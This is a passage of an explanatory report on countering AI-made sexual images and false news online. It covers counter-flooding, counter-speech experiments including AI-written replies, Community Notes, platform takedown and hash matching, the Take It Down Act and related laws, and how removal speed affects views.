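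Governments and victims also need different things from flooding. Officials who fear a riot can let thousands of people read about it as long as too few turn up to cause trouble, whereas a woman in a fake sexual image is harmed by each person who sees it. Even solid proof that flooding had kept a Chinese city calm would therefore be weak evidence that it could protect her.

If Roberts is right about impatience, flooding should work best on people with only a passing interest. It might keep a Swift fan looking for tour dates from seeing the fakes, but someone determined to find them will keep scrolling or try another search term. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to see search results with or without the flood and recording which posts they open.

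Defences against political spam can also catch volunteers. At the time of the Russian attack, Twitter's spam rules targeted accounts that posted duplicates, posted frequently to multiple hashtags or put irrelevant material under trending topics. K-pop fans do much the same when they fill a hashtag with fancams. The registration patterns that Verkamp and Gupta found would be a safer signal, because thousands of fans don't register their accounts in one block.

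### Is counter-flooding a form of censorship?

In Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored* (2020), Roberts describes flooding as a form of censorship. A critic could fairly say that the tag cleaners and Swift's fans were using a censor's method. This criticism has some support in economic theory. Kominers and Shapiro (2026) apply one model to state censorship, "flooding the zone" and social media moderation, and conclude that a moderator can robustly change what people do only by removing information. On that view, a flood matters only to the extent that it keeps people from learning something. But the model also covers ordinary moderation, so sharing a mechanism with censorship isn't enough to make flooding wrong.

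Defenders of counter-flooding can argue that it differs from government flooding in its aim, consent and openness. The tag cleaners were hiding photographs of Bianca Devins, a murdered teenager, which nobody needs to see to take part in public life, whereas the Zhanggong office seems to have been drawing attention away from riots. A woman in a fake sexual image never agreed to its circulation and may welcome a flood, while citizens never agreed to have news of a riot hidden from them. However, volunteers don't always ask the victim, and Devins could not be asked. Swift's fans announced their purpose in the hashtag #ProtectTaylorSwift, but Chinese officials posed as ordinary citizens, and Roberts describes flooding as a way to steer people without obvious censorship.

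This is a convincing defence of burying sexual images. It is a much weaker defence of flooding #WhiteLivesMatter, where K-pop fans acted openly but buried political speech and hindered a planned day of action. Preventing people from organising is also the aim that King and colleagues attribute to the Chinese government. Unlike the government, the fans had no power to arrest anyone who kept posting. That is a large difference, but white supremacists who openly flooded #BlackLivesMatter would have no such power either.

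## Experiments on counter-speech

Counter-speech hides nothing, so it largely escapes the complaint that it uses a censor's method. It works only if it changes what somebody thinks or does. *Counterspeech*, a literature review (Buerger, 2024), notes that some platform executives have promoted it as a way to reduce hate without citing evidence. Researchers have since collected a fair amount of evidence, mostly on Twitter and mostly about racist posts.

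A reply can reach the poster, onlookers and the person attacked. The poster may delete the post out of shame or worry about who is reading. Onlookers may see that others object and decide not to like or share the post. The person attacked may feel less alone. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), another review, mentions support for victims as one reason to prefer counter-speech to removal in some cases. Researchers know much more about how replies affect posters and onlookers than about how they affect victims, because it is easy to check whether a tweet is still up and how many likes it has. The field experiments described here did not measure whether replies helped victims.

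### Replies to racist tweets

Early experiments varied who was speaking. In 2017 Kevin Munger published an experiment in which bots reprimanded Twitter users for racist harassment. Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, credit this work with showing that a speaker's social status affects how well a reply works. In their own experiment, they kept the speaker the same and varied the message.

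The analysis covers 1,350 people who posted racist or xenophobic tweets in English between November 2020 and January 2021. About 40 percent, chosen at random, received no reply. The rest received one public reply within a day from a researcher-run account that gave no hint of gender or ethnicity. Some replies appealed to empathy, for example by saying that such language hurts African Americans. Others warned that friends and family could see the tweet, and a third group used a funny animal picture with a caption asking the person to stop tweeting.

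Only empathetic replies had a consistent effect. People who received one were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the tweet than people who received none. Over the next four weeks, they also posted an average of 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets. But they posted 91.6 fewer tweets of all kinds, and the xenophobic share did not fall significantly, so the replies may just have made people tweet less overall.

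The statistical evidence for the headline result is also weaker than it first appears. The researchers tested six outcomes, which raises the chance of finding an effect by luck. After they adjusted for this, none of the three effects was significant on its own at the usual 5 percent level, though a joint test across outcomes was.

A larger experiment by several of the same researchers gives firmer evidence on deletion. In *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups reduces hate*, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,102 users, probably all in the United States, who had posted xenophobic tweets in the winter of 2021–22. Three kinds of reply encouraged the poster to see the tweet from the other side. One asked them to imagine how it felt to read the tweet, another asked them to recall the last time somebody attacked them online, and the third told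 them about a friend hurt by such tweets. A fourth kind only expressed disapproval.

Of the users who received no reply, 5.1 percent deleted their tweet. The figure was 6.6 percent after a disapproving reply, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and 8.7 percent after one of the perspective replies, a difference that probably isn't. That is about one extra deletion for every 28 perspective replies. The replies had no clear effect on how much xenophobic material people posted over the following four weeks.

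Onlookers seem to have reacted too. Tweets that drew a perspective reply averaged 0.91 likes, compared with 1.98 for tweets that drew none, although this result is weaker after adjustment for multiple tests. The researchers counted deleted tweets as having no likes, which exaggerates the difference, but the extra deletions would explain only about 0.07 likes of it unless people mostly deleted their popular tweets.

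Of the 418 responses that posters wrote to the researchers' messages, only 13 were apologetic, 180 repeated the hateful message or attacked the account that had replied, and the rest were neutral. In *Echoes of Discord*, Song, Perez and colleagues (2025) collected 5,723 cases from Reddit in which somebody objected to a hateful comment and the conversation continued. The original poster did not return in 33 percent of them, returned without hateful language in 47 percent, and returned with more hate in 20 percent. The study had no comparison group of unchallenged hateful comments, so these figures don't show what effect the objections had.

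The tweets in the 2021–22 experiment had tiny audiences. A typical tweet got about two likes, so a stranger's objection would be hard to miss. The poster and most onlookers might never see an objection to a viral post like the Swift fake that collected 24,000 reposts.

### When an AI writes the reply

Researchers in both of these experiments used stock messages with small variations. A large language model can write a specific reply to each post, thousands of times a day. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) tested whether tailoring replies this way helps in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*.

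The researchers studied 2,664 X users who had posted hateful content in June and July 2024. Some users received a stock reply modelled on earlier experiments, while others received a reply that Meta's Llama 3 model had written about their particular post. Each type came in two versions, one appealing to empathy and one warning of consequences. A control group received no reply. The researchers checked the tone of every message and posted it from a human-run account. They then tracked the users for two weeks.

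The stock warning did best. Users who received it went on to write an average of 8.04 hateful posts, compared with 9.07 in the control group and 9.16 among users who received a warning from Llama 3. Empathetic messages, which had looked promising in 2020, appeared to make people less willing to delete the post, regardless of who had written the message.

| Experiment | Reply | Deleted with no reply | Deleted after the reply |
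|---|---|---|---|
| Gennaro and colleagues | Perspective, stock | 5.1% | 8.7% |
| Gennaro and colleagues | Disapproval, stock | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| Bär and colleagues | Empathy, stock | 7.1% | 3.9% |
| Bär and colleagues | Empathy, AI-written | 7.1% | 3.7% |
| Bär and colleagues | Warning, stock | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| Bär and colleagues | Warning, AI-written | 7.1% | 5.2% |

Bär and colleagues suggest that X had become more hostile since the earlier experiments, so posters had less to fear from behaving badly. That could be right, but chance may also have played a part. Of the 18 comparisons in the main analysis, four are statistically significant at the 5 percent level, all with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. If the replies had no effect, about one such result would be expected. The four results are not separate pieces of evidence, however, because the comparisons share the same groups of users.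 The experiment therefore does not establish that the replies backfired, but it does make it hard to believe that tailored replies from Llama 3 worked much better than stock ones.

Llama 3 is also an old model, and current ones write much better. Better writing may not help if posters recognise a machine and resent being lectured, which is one explanation Bär and colleagues offer. People do seem to like tailored replies when researchers ask them for ratings. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports this result, but it did not measure what hateful posters do after receiving such a reply.

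AI-written replies may have more effect on onlookers. In a Polish experiment, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues posted 753 automatic replies under tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees (*LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, 2023). Engagement fell by more than 20 percent for the original tweets with at least ten views. That fits the drop in likes in the American experiment and suggests that a reply can be worth posting even if the person it addresses ignores it.

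In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what onlookers think. They recruited 52 people, with an average age of 20, who opposed hate speech but usually kept quiet about it. Each person read eight hateful posts on an imitation of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. After each post came a reply from "Civilbot", labelled as the platform's own bot. The researchers had generated the replies with OpenAI's GPT-5.

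Participants gave the replies 3.33 out of 5 for credibility but only 2.84 for the strength of their reasons. They preferred facts and arguments to emotional appeals. They responded especially poorly to declarations of solidarity, and one participant said that such a statement from a robot "changes nothing".

The bot had only a small effect on people's willingness to speak up, and interviews suggest why. Some participants felt encouraged to join in, while others felt that the bot had answered for them and that a like was enough. When it argued badly, some lost confidence and others wanted to step in and argue better. A platform that posted a bot's reply under every hateful comment might therefore end up with fewer objections from people. The experiment didn't include human-written replies for comparison, so some of these reactions may not be specific to bots.

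### Organised replies on German Twitter

A single reply from a stranger is a weak intervention, and volunteers often work in groups. The closest thing to a test of mass counter-speech comes from Germany, where two organised groups competed to dominate the replies to news outlets and politicians.

Reconquista Germanica was a far-right group that formed before the 2017 federal election to help the party Alternative für Deutschland. It may have had 5,000 active members at its peak, and its leaders issued daily orders on whom to attack. Reconquista Internet began in late April 2018 after the television host Jan Böhmermann called for a response. By about 10 May it had 62,000 registered users on the chat service Discord, but within a few months only 4,000 to 5,000 were still active. Its members answered calls for help from people under attack and were expected, under its code of conduct, to reply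 with respect.

In *Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online*, Garland, Young and colleagues (2020) analysed 181,370 Twitter conversations from 2015 to 2018 that began with tweets from 23 prominent accounts. They trained a program on more than nine million tweets from members of the hate and counter-speech groups, then used it to classify tweets in the conversations as hate, counter-speech or neutral by how closely their language resembled each group's. The program's scores closely matched human raters' judgments.

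Until May 2018, roughly 30 percent of the tweets were hateful and 13 percent were counter-speech. By about September, the hateful share had fallen to around 25 percent and counter-speech had risen to 21 or 22 percent.

Much of that fall could be dilution. If 100 tweets include 30 hateful ones and 13 of counter-speech, adding 11 more counter-speech tweets raises counter-speech to about 22 percent of the total and lowers hate to 27 percent, although nobody has posted any less hate. Dilution could therefore account for around three of the five percentage points. The other two might reflect a real change in behaviour, but Garland and colleagues make no causal claim, because they had no comparable set of conversations that Reconquista Internet left alone.

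Missing tweets are unlikely to explain the fall in hate. The researchers collected the conversations between June and December 2018, so Twitter and its users had years to delete hateful tweets from 2015 but only months to delete recent ones. These deletions would make hate appear to rise over time.

The improvement may not have lasted. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (Lasser, Herderich and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the German data with new measures and describes a brief dip after Reconquista Internet appeared, followed by a rise that had not reached the old level when the data ended. Among the kinds of reply it compares, plain opinions without insults were followed by the least hate, and sarcasm often helped. Facts and other constructive comments were followed by less toxic language but more speech that resembled one of the two extreme groups.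 Empathetic replies were too rare to evaluate, so this work can't settle the disagreement between the experiments.

Counter-speech by large groups can also cause problems. Lasser and colleagues mention #iamhere, an international counter-speech network that requires members to be respectful and stay on topic. Critics accused the network of bullying after so many members replied to a post that they overwhelmed the conversation. Even if each reply was polite, readers would have had trouble telling the result from flooding.

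### Corrections and Community Notes

A false claim gives the person replying something definite to correct, but correcting the poster can still backfire. In a 2021 field experiment on Twitter, Mohsen Mosleh and co-authors found that people shared worse material after another user corrected them for posting false political news.

X's Community Notes put a correction on the post itself, addressed to everyone who sees it. Users propose notes and rate one another's proposals. A note appears only if enough people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

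Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note. Only 6,757 of them (17 percent) received one. To estimate what would have happened to each of these posts without its note, the researchers compared it with a mix of posts that never received one, chosen so that their combined views, likes, replies and reposts had followed the same path until the note appeared. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier, and correctly found no effect during that hour.

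Notes cut later reposts by almost half but had a much smaller effect on views. The last column below can be calculated from the other two. For example, if a note cuts later reposts by 46.1 percent but all reposts by only 11.6 percent, about a quarter of the reposts were still to come when it appeared.

| Measure | Reduction after the note | Reduction over the post's life | Share that came before the note |
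|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% | 75% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% | 70% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% | 68% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% | 59% |

The speed of a note therefore greatly affects how many reposts it prevents. A note that appeared as soon as a false claim was posted, and had the same proportional effect, would cut reposts by 46 percent instead of 12, but views by only 13.5 percent. The true figures for very early notes may be higher, because preventing an early repost also prevents the reposts that would have followed from it. Slaughter and colleagues did find the largest absolute reductions when notes came early.

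Notes had larger effects on posts with pictures or video, and on posts where the note's author raised concerns about altered media. That makes them a promising response to fakes like the photograph of the Lancaster bridge. Notes may also leave people better informed, a benefit that view counts would miss, but the study measured engagement, not belief.

AI could speed up the writing of corrections, though early attempts were poor. In *Debunking with Dialogue*, Lisker, Gottschalk and Mihaljević asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral to answer conspiracy theories using strategies from psychological research. The answers were often generic or repetitive, but all three models are now out of date. Faster writing would not shorten the wait for enough users to rate a note helpful.

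### Why sexual images are different

These results are of little use in deciding how to respond to NCII, which does harm whether or not viewers are fooled. A Community Note may protect the victim's reputation with people who believed the picture was real, but notes hardly reduce viewing. If a note had appeared immediately on the Swift post with 45 million views and cut views by the average 13.5 percent, the post would still have had about 39 million.

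Appeals to the poster's empathy also seem less likely to work against synthetic media than against hateful posts. Somebody who posts a slur in anger may not have thought about how it feels to read it, but somebody who posts a fake nude of a former partner may want to hurt her, and a reply describing her pain would confirm that he has succeeded. Warnings about consequences seem more likely to work on such people, particularly where they could face legal penalties, but the only evidence for warnings is one experiment on hateful posts.

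A reply, including an angry one from a fan, can also push the image up a ranked feed. Gennaro and colleagues left neutral replies out of their experiment because such replies might have made hateful tweets more visible.

A small boost in a post's views can cancel the benefit of replying to it. Suppose a reply raises the chance that the poster deletes the image from 5.1 to 8.7 percent, as the perspective replies did for xenophobic tweets, and that deletion is immediate. The reply then prevents just under 4 percent of the views the image would otherwise have received. If it also brings the surviving posts about 4 percent more views, there is no net benefit, and a larger boost does harm. Fewer likes from onlookers might offset some of the boost, but nobody has measured either effect for sexual images.

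Replies to racist tweets usually defend a group, whereas a reply to NCII defends one identifiable person. A well-meaning supporter who names the victim helps strangers identify her and may make the post easier to find in searches for her name. Supporters can avoid this by writing to her privately and reporting the image without commenting on it.

The research suggests that counter-speech is most promising as a way to influence onlookers. If a visible objection makes people less willing to repost a racist tweet or a false claim, it might also make them less willing to repost a fake nude. Testing this in public would be hard to justify, because researchers would have to find abusive images and leave them up for comparison. A platform could instead block every attempt to share a sexual image of a real person, show a warning to a random half of the users who try, and count how many in each group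 try again.

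## How takedown works and where it fails

A platform has to know about an image before it can delete it or stop people from sharing it. With NCII, it usually finds out from the victim. Suppose a woman hears from a friend that a fake nude of her is on a social media site. She has to find the post, report it and wait for a decision. If the platform deletes the post, somebody still has to look for copies, and the person who posted it may object.

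### Finding and reporting the image

The woman will probably need a link or a screenshot to file a report, so she has to look for the picture. For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025), Li, Kennon and colleagues interviewed 13 people in the United States who had experienced NCII and had at least begun to report it. One had nude photos stolen in a Snapchat breach and no longer had copies. To report the photos, this person had to find them on the site hosting them and take screenshots, then did so five more times as reports failed or new copies went up.

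Harlan, Jo and Crockett point out in *Mapping the Burden*, the Harvard white paper on intimate-image abuse, that when a victim searches for an image, a ranking system may treat the searches as a sign of interest and show the image to more people.

Next, the woman has to choose a category. Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on seven services between February and May 2026. Reddit listed non-consensual intimate media as a main category, X put it under "Private or Non-Consensual Content", and TikTok split it between violence and sexual content. The white paper also cites the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, which counted 31 terms for such images on eight platforms.

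Many cases fit several reporting categories at once. Somebody stole erotic photos from a person Li and colleagues interviewed, impersonated the interviewee on Instagram and solicited sex from their followers. The reporting form accepted only one kind of violation, so the victim searched online for advice on whether impersonation, harassment or inappropriate content was most likely to get a response.

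Sensible precautions can also make abuse harder to report. One woman repeatedly blocked and unblocked a man who was threatening to share her photos on Reddit, and then could no longer report him there. On Discord, she lost the evidence she needed when she deleted his messages.

Three of the 13 people could stop dealing with their case within about half a day. Seven needed months or years, and two were still reporting images when interviewed. The sample is too small to show how common any of this is, and it leaves out people who gave up before reporting. The interviews took place in 2025, before US law required platforms to remove NCII on request.

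### What X did with 50 reports

After the woman files her report, a moderator or a program decides whether the picture breaks a rule. This is harder for NCII than for most other material, because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. On a platform that allows adult nudity, the same image could be lawful pornography or abuse.

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), by Li, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Michigan, tested how X handled reports of such media. To avoid using pictures of real victims, the researchers generated nude images of five women who did not exist, and used face recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. Ten new accounts each posted all five images, for a total of 50 posts.

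The researchers then posed as the women in the pictures. They reported the posts from five accounts under X's rule against non-consensual nudity. For the other five, they filed notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly after receiving a valid notice.

| | Copyright notice | Nudity report |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed within three weeks | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
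| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | – |
| Accounts that X suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Average views per post | 7.4 | 9.1 |

The slowest copyright removal took just under 25 hours. X deleted all the reported images of each woman within minutes of one another, so the test is closer to five independent cases per group than 25. Even so, a split of five out of five against none out of five would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

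The reports differed in more than their legal basis. A short copyright notice had failed in an earlier trial, so the researchers used a longer message for copyright than for nudity. It is hard to believe that a few extra sentences explain a result of 25 to nothing, however. Li, the lead author, concluded that X "responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies", according to Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*

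The audit doesn't show what X does when a fake goes viral, because hardly anybody saw the test images. For a victim who isn't famous, though, it is probably a better guide than Taylor Swift's case.

Copyright law is a poor substitute for a rule on intimate images. The copyright in a photo normally belongs to whoever took it, so a woman may own the copyright in a selfie but not in a picture her former partner took. X also passes the name, email address and street address on a copyright notice to the person who posted the image, so a woman hiding from that person can't safely send one.

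### Finding copies by their fingerprints

In a test before their main audit, Li and colleagues found that a copyright report on one post did not lead X to remove a duplicate, even when the same account had posted both. Unless the platform looks for copies, the woman depicted has to find and report each one.

Platforms can automate takedown with hash matching. A program turns a picture into a compact fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known harmful files. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different exact hash, because an exact hash depends on every byte of the file, whereas a perceptual hash depends on roughly what the picture looks like.

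A simple perceptual hash works like this:

1. Shrink the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares.
2. Write 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others, which gives a string of 64 digits.
3. Compare two pictures by counting the positions where their digits differ.

Resizing a picture changes few, if any, of the digits in its perceptual hash. A slight crop shifts the whole image a little and changes more digits, but the cropped copy's hash may still be close enough to match. After a large enough edit, the two hashes are no more alike than those of two unrelated pictures.

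The platform has to decide how many differences to allow. Suppose it treats two pictures as a match if they differ in at most 10 of the 64 digits. If the digits of unrelated pictures agreed only by chance, like coin tosses, they would match about once in 100 million comparisons. Allowing 20 differences would catch more edited copies, but unrelated pictures would then match about once in 540 comparisons.

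Even at the stricter setting, a platform with a million fingerprints on its list would wrongly flag about one upload in 100, because it would compare each new upload with all of them. Real systems reduce these errors by using longer fingerprints.

The law firm Orrick writes in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) that perceptual hashing can detect edited copies, while Li and colleagues warn that such copies can get past it. Both are right, because whether a copy is detected depends on the size of the edit and the number of differences the platform allows.

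StopNCII.org, a free service for adults, uses hash matching across several participating companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, Reddit and X. The victim selects a picture on her phone or computer, and software on that device makes the fingerprint. She can do this before anyone has posted the picture. Only the fingerprint is sent to the companies, which should appeal to people like the person in the Li and colleagues interviews who had to send Google nude screenshots and worried that hackers might get them.

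StopNCII can only help with a picture that the victim has, which is a serious limitation with AI fakes because she may not have seen the image before it spread. Anyone with an ordinary photo of her can also generate ten different nudes from it, each with its own fingerprint, so removing one does not help a program recognise the other nine. Face recognition might find them, but the platform would have to scan everyone's uploads for her face, and a match would not show whether she had consented.

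### The Take It Down Act

Donald Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, and platforms had a year to prepare for its removal rules. The rules cover both real intimate images and ones made or altered with AI. They apply to most services that host users' material, including social media, messaging apps and video-sharing sites, but not to email or internet providers.

Under the Act, a valid request has four parts, according to Orrick:

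- the signature of the person shown, or of somebody authorised to act for them
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual
- contact details

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image, and it must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces these rules. In a notice to businesses, the FTC (2026) puts the possible penalty at $53,088 per violation. If X ignored 25 valid requests today, as it ignored the 25 nudity reports in the Michigan audit, it could owe about $1.3 million, assuming each request counts as one violation.

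The word "identical" matters a great deal. Suppose the woman reports one post, and another post on the same platform shows one of the following:

| Content of the other post | Exact hash | Perceptual hash | Must the platform remove it after the first request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same file | Match | Match | Yes, if reasonable efforts would find it |
| A slightly cropped copy | No match | Probably a match | Unclear |
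| A heavily edited copy | No match | Possibly no match | Probably not |
| A new AI image of her | No match | No match | No, she has to file another request |

The last column gives a plain reading of the Act, which no court seems to have tested on this point. Orrick notes that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is also uncertain.

The Act doesn't cover some sexualised fakes. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, points out in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that pictures of people in bikinis or lingerie don't meet the Act's definition of an intimate image. X's chatbot Grok was producing such fakes in early 2026. A platform can still remove them under its own rules, but the 48-hour deadline doesn't apply.

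The Act also leaves the searching to the victim. The 48 hours begin only when the platform receives a valid request, so the weeks she may spend looking for the picture don't count. If the picture turns up on another site, she has to send that site a new request.

### Enforcement since May 2026

Shortly before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. On 19 May 2026, the FTC began enforcing the rules and opened a website for complaints about platforms. The next day, it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. The companies appeared to have no process for requesting removal. According to the FTC's template, the letters are not a formal finding that anyone broke the law.

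On 23 September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still inviting complaints about missed deadlines. By early December, no FTC case against a platform under the Act seems to have become public. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reported that advocates expected proper implementation to require taking companies to court.

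Prosecutors have moved faster against individuals. The Act also makes it a crime to publish NCII, and in September a man received the first sentence under it, 15 years in prison, for offences that included threats of violence as well as real and AI-made sexual images (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). In *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group that supports the Act, cites the seizure of two website domains as proof of enforcement. Neither the sentence nor the seizure shows whether an ordinary platform removes an image within 48 hours of a request.

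There is better evidence that platforms have set up reporting forms. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes three checks of 16 services between 12 and 19 May 2026. By the deadline, the reporters had found a way to report sexual deepfakes on every service except Apple's App Store. They did not test whether the services acted on reports. X already had a nudity form in 2024, but the Michigan researchers' reports through it had no effect. Repeating their audit with X's new Take It Down option would show whether the law has made a difference.

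### Deadlines in Britain and the European Union

Britain is adopting the same deadline. In February 2026, the government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would require technology companies to take down NCII within 48 hours. Harlan and colleagues note that British law goes further than the American Act by making it a crime to create a sexual deepfake, even if nobody publishes it.

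The European Union's Digital Services Act covers all illegal content but, unlike the US law, sets no fixed deadline for removing it. Platforms must handle notices in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". A platform that knows it is hosting illegal material can lose its protection from liability if it doesn't act expeditiously. A victim in the EU may therefore have to argue about what "timely" means to show that a platform is late.

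The European law gives more protection to the person whose post is removed. A platform must give reasons for the removal and, unless it is a small company, let the user appeal through an internal complaints system. Platforms above that size must also suspend the handling of notices from anyone who keeps filing obviously unfounded ones after a warning.

### Wrongful removals and false notices

The American Act does not require platforms to offer an appeal and sets no penalty for a false request. It also protects platforms from liability when they remove a lawful post in good faith. Pfefferkorn told Indicator that all of this pushes platforms to "just remove it".

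Suppose a platform thinks that a request has only a 5 percent chance of being valid. If the FTC penalised every violation, refusing the request would carry an expected penalty of about $2,650, while granting it would carry none. Enforcement is nowhere near that strict, so the real incentive is weaker, but it still favours granting the request.

Some criticism comes from people who work with victims. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a US helpline for victims of NCII, said the lack of safeguards made the Act "highly susceptible to abuse", according to Harlan and colleagues. It also warned that people whose lawful posts are taken down might have no recourse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaign for free expression online, raised similar objections before the Act passed.

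Pfefferkorn expects false takedown requests to do the most harm to sex workers who post their own pictures, trans people and critics of the government. Trump told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too," which gave those critics some reason to worry.

The Michigan audit offers some support for these fears. The researchers sent copyright notices under the names of five invented women, with addresses picked at random, and X removed every image. If X checks Take It Down Act requests no more carefully, someone with a grudge could probably get lawful pictures removed the same way.

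Supporters of fast removal reply that the two kinds of mistake are not equally bad. Harlan and colleagues argue that platforms should remove a reported image straight away and restore it if it turns out not to be NCII. A lawful picture would be offline for a while, which they consider far less harmful than leaving a real case of abuse up during the review. (One of them has worked as a consultant for both StopNCII and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative.)

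This argument is strong when the disputed post is a nude picture, but much weaker when somebody files a false request against a news report or a political joke, because the post may be worthless by the time it is restored. The argument also depends on a working appeal, which Harlan and colleagues want but the Act does not require. Congress could keep the 48-hour deadline and add an appeal and penalties for false requests. Victims would lose very little, and most of the critics' objections would be easier to answer.

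Nobody outside the platforms knows how many lawful posts they have removed so far, and the Act does not require them to publish anything. In Techdirt, Pfefferkorn asked companies to publish the number of requests they receive, reject and later reverse, and thought the end of 2026 was a reasonable target.

### Why false news rarely has a removal deadline

The Take It Down Act would not have applied to the fake picture of the damaged bridge in Lancaster, even if it had spread in the United States, mainly because false statements are often lawful. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and declined to treat falsehood alone as a reason to deny speech constitutional protection. A false claim may still be illegal for another reason, such as being defamatory or part of a fraud.

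The Digital Services Act has a similar limit because its notices cover only illegal content, not lawful falsehoods. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, but they can do that by labelling a post or ranking it lower instead of removing it.

Even if lawmakers wanted a removal duty for false news, they would find it hard to decide whose word to accept. A woman in a fake nude knows that she did not consent, and the platform can act on her signed statement. On the night of the Lancaster earthquake, nobody could have signed a reliable statement about the bridge until somebody had checked it. By then a correction was available, long before a 48-hour deadline would have expired.

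A duty to delete false claims would also require somebody to decide what is false, and governments have an obvious interest in making that decision. Narrower proposals raise free speech concerns too. In June 2026, a bill that would let people report AI deepfakes for removal cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee after several senators had raised First Amendment concerns, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

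Platforms can still delete false news under their own rules. But when someone reports a fake picture or video of a bridge, the law usually sets no deadline for the platform to act.

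## How quickly content must be removed

A post can collect most of its views long before a 48-hour deadline runs out. Suppose an abusive image has a half-life of six hours. Half of all the views it would ever get come in the first six hours, half of the remainder in the next six, and so on. If H is the half-life, removing the image at time T prevents a share

2^(−T/H)

of its views. Removal after 17 hours, about as long as the most-viewed Swift post stayed up, prevents about 14 percent. Removal after 48 hours prevents about 0.4 percent.

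Real half-lives vary enormously. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, repeatedly checked the view counts of about 5,000 tweets and found that the median tweet got half of its first day's views within about 80 minutes. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, cite estimates of 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube. The formula then gives these shares of views prevented:

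| Half-life | Removal after 1 hour | After 17 hours | After 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 minutes (Twitter) | 59% | 0.01% | almost none |
| 6 hours (invented) | 89% | 14% | 0.4% |
| 20 hours (Instagram) | 97% | 55% | 19% |
| 8.8 days (YouTube) | 99.7% | 95% | 85% |

T is measured from the upload, but a legal deadline runs from the victim's report. If a woman finds and reports the six-hour image after three days and the platform then takes its full 48 hours, removal prevents about one view in a million. Removing the image as soon as she reported it would have prevented only about one in 4,000. For many victims the deadline never starts because they don't report the abuse. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a survey covering several countries, 30.9 percent of victims had neither reported the abuse nor told anyone about it.

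### What late removals have prevented

The half-life formula understates the value of late removal, because views of real posts tail off more slowly than it predicts. *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) followed Facebook posts from news and entertainment pages. According to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025), the study covered 2.6 million posts from the summer of 2023, and the median post took three hours to get half of its engagement (likes, comments and shares). With a strict three-hour half-life, almost no engagement would come after the first two days, but 16.5 percent did.

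Facebook removed well under 1 percent of the posts. Edelson and colleagues predicted how much engagement each removed post would have drawn if it had stayed up, and they estimate that removal prevented 24 to 30 percent of that engagement. Most of the removed posts were spam, so the result may not apply to sexual images.

Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) found much the same in an earlier study, *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, of American news pages on Facebook around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In the weeks before the attack, removed posts had been up for a median of at least 21 hours, and removal prevented about 21 percent of their expected engagement. Nearly a week after the attack, Facebook began deleting older posts. Deletions more than 30 hours after publication prevented only 0.6 percent of expected engagement. The data exclude anything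 Facebook blocked before publication, so these figures understate the overall effect of its moderation.

Facebook was also slowest to remove viral posts, where speed mattered most. Of the 3,843 posts removed before the attack, only 61 had gone viral, but they accounted for 45 percent of the engagement. These viral posts stayed up for a median of 24 hours. In the hour before the typical removal, a viral post gained 1,583 likes, comments and shares on average, compared with 7.5 for other posts. Moderators with limited time should therefore review posts that are spreading first.

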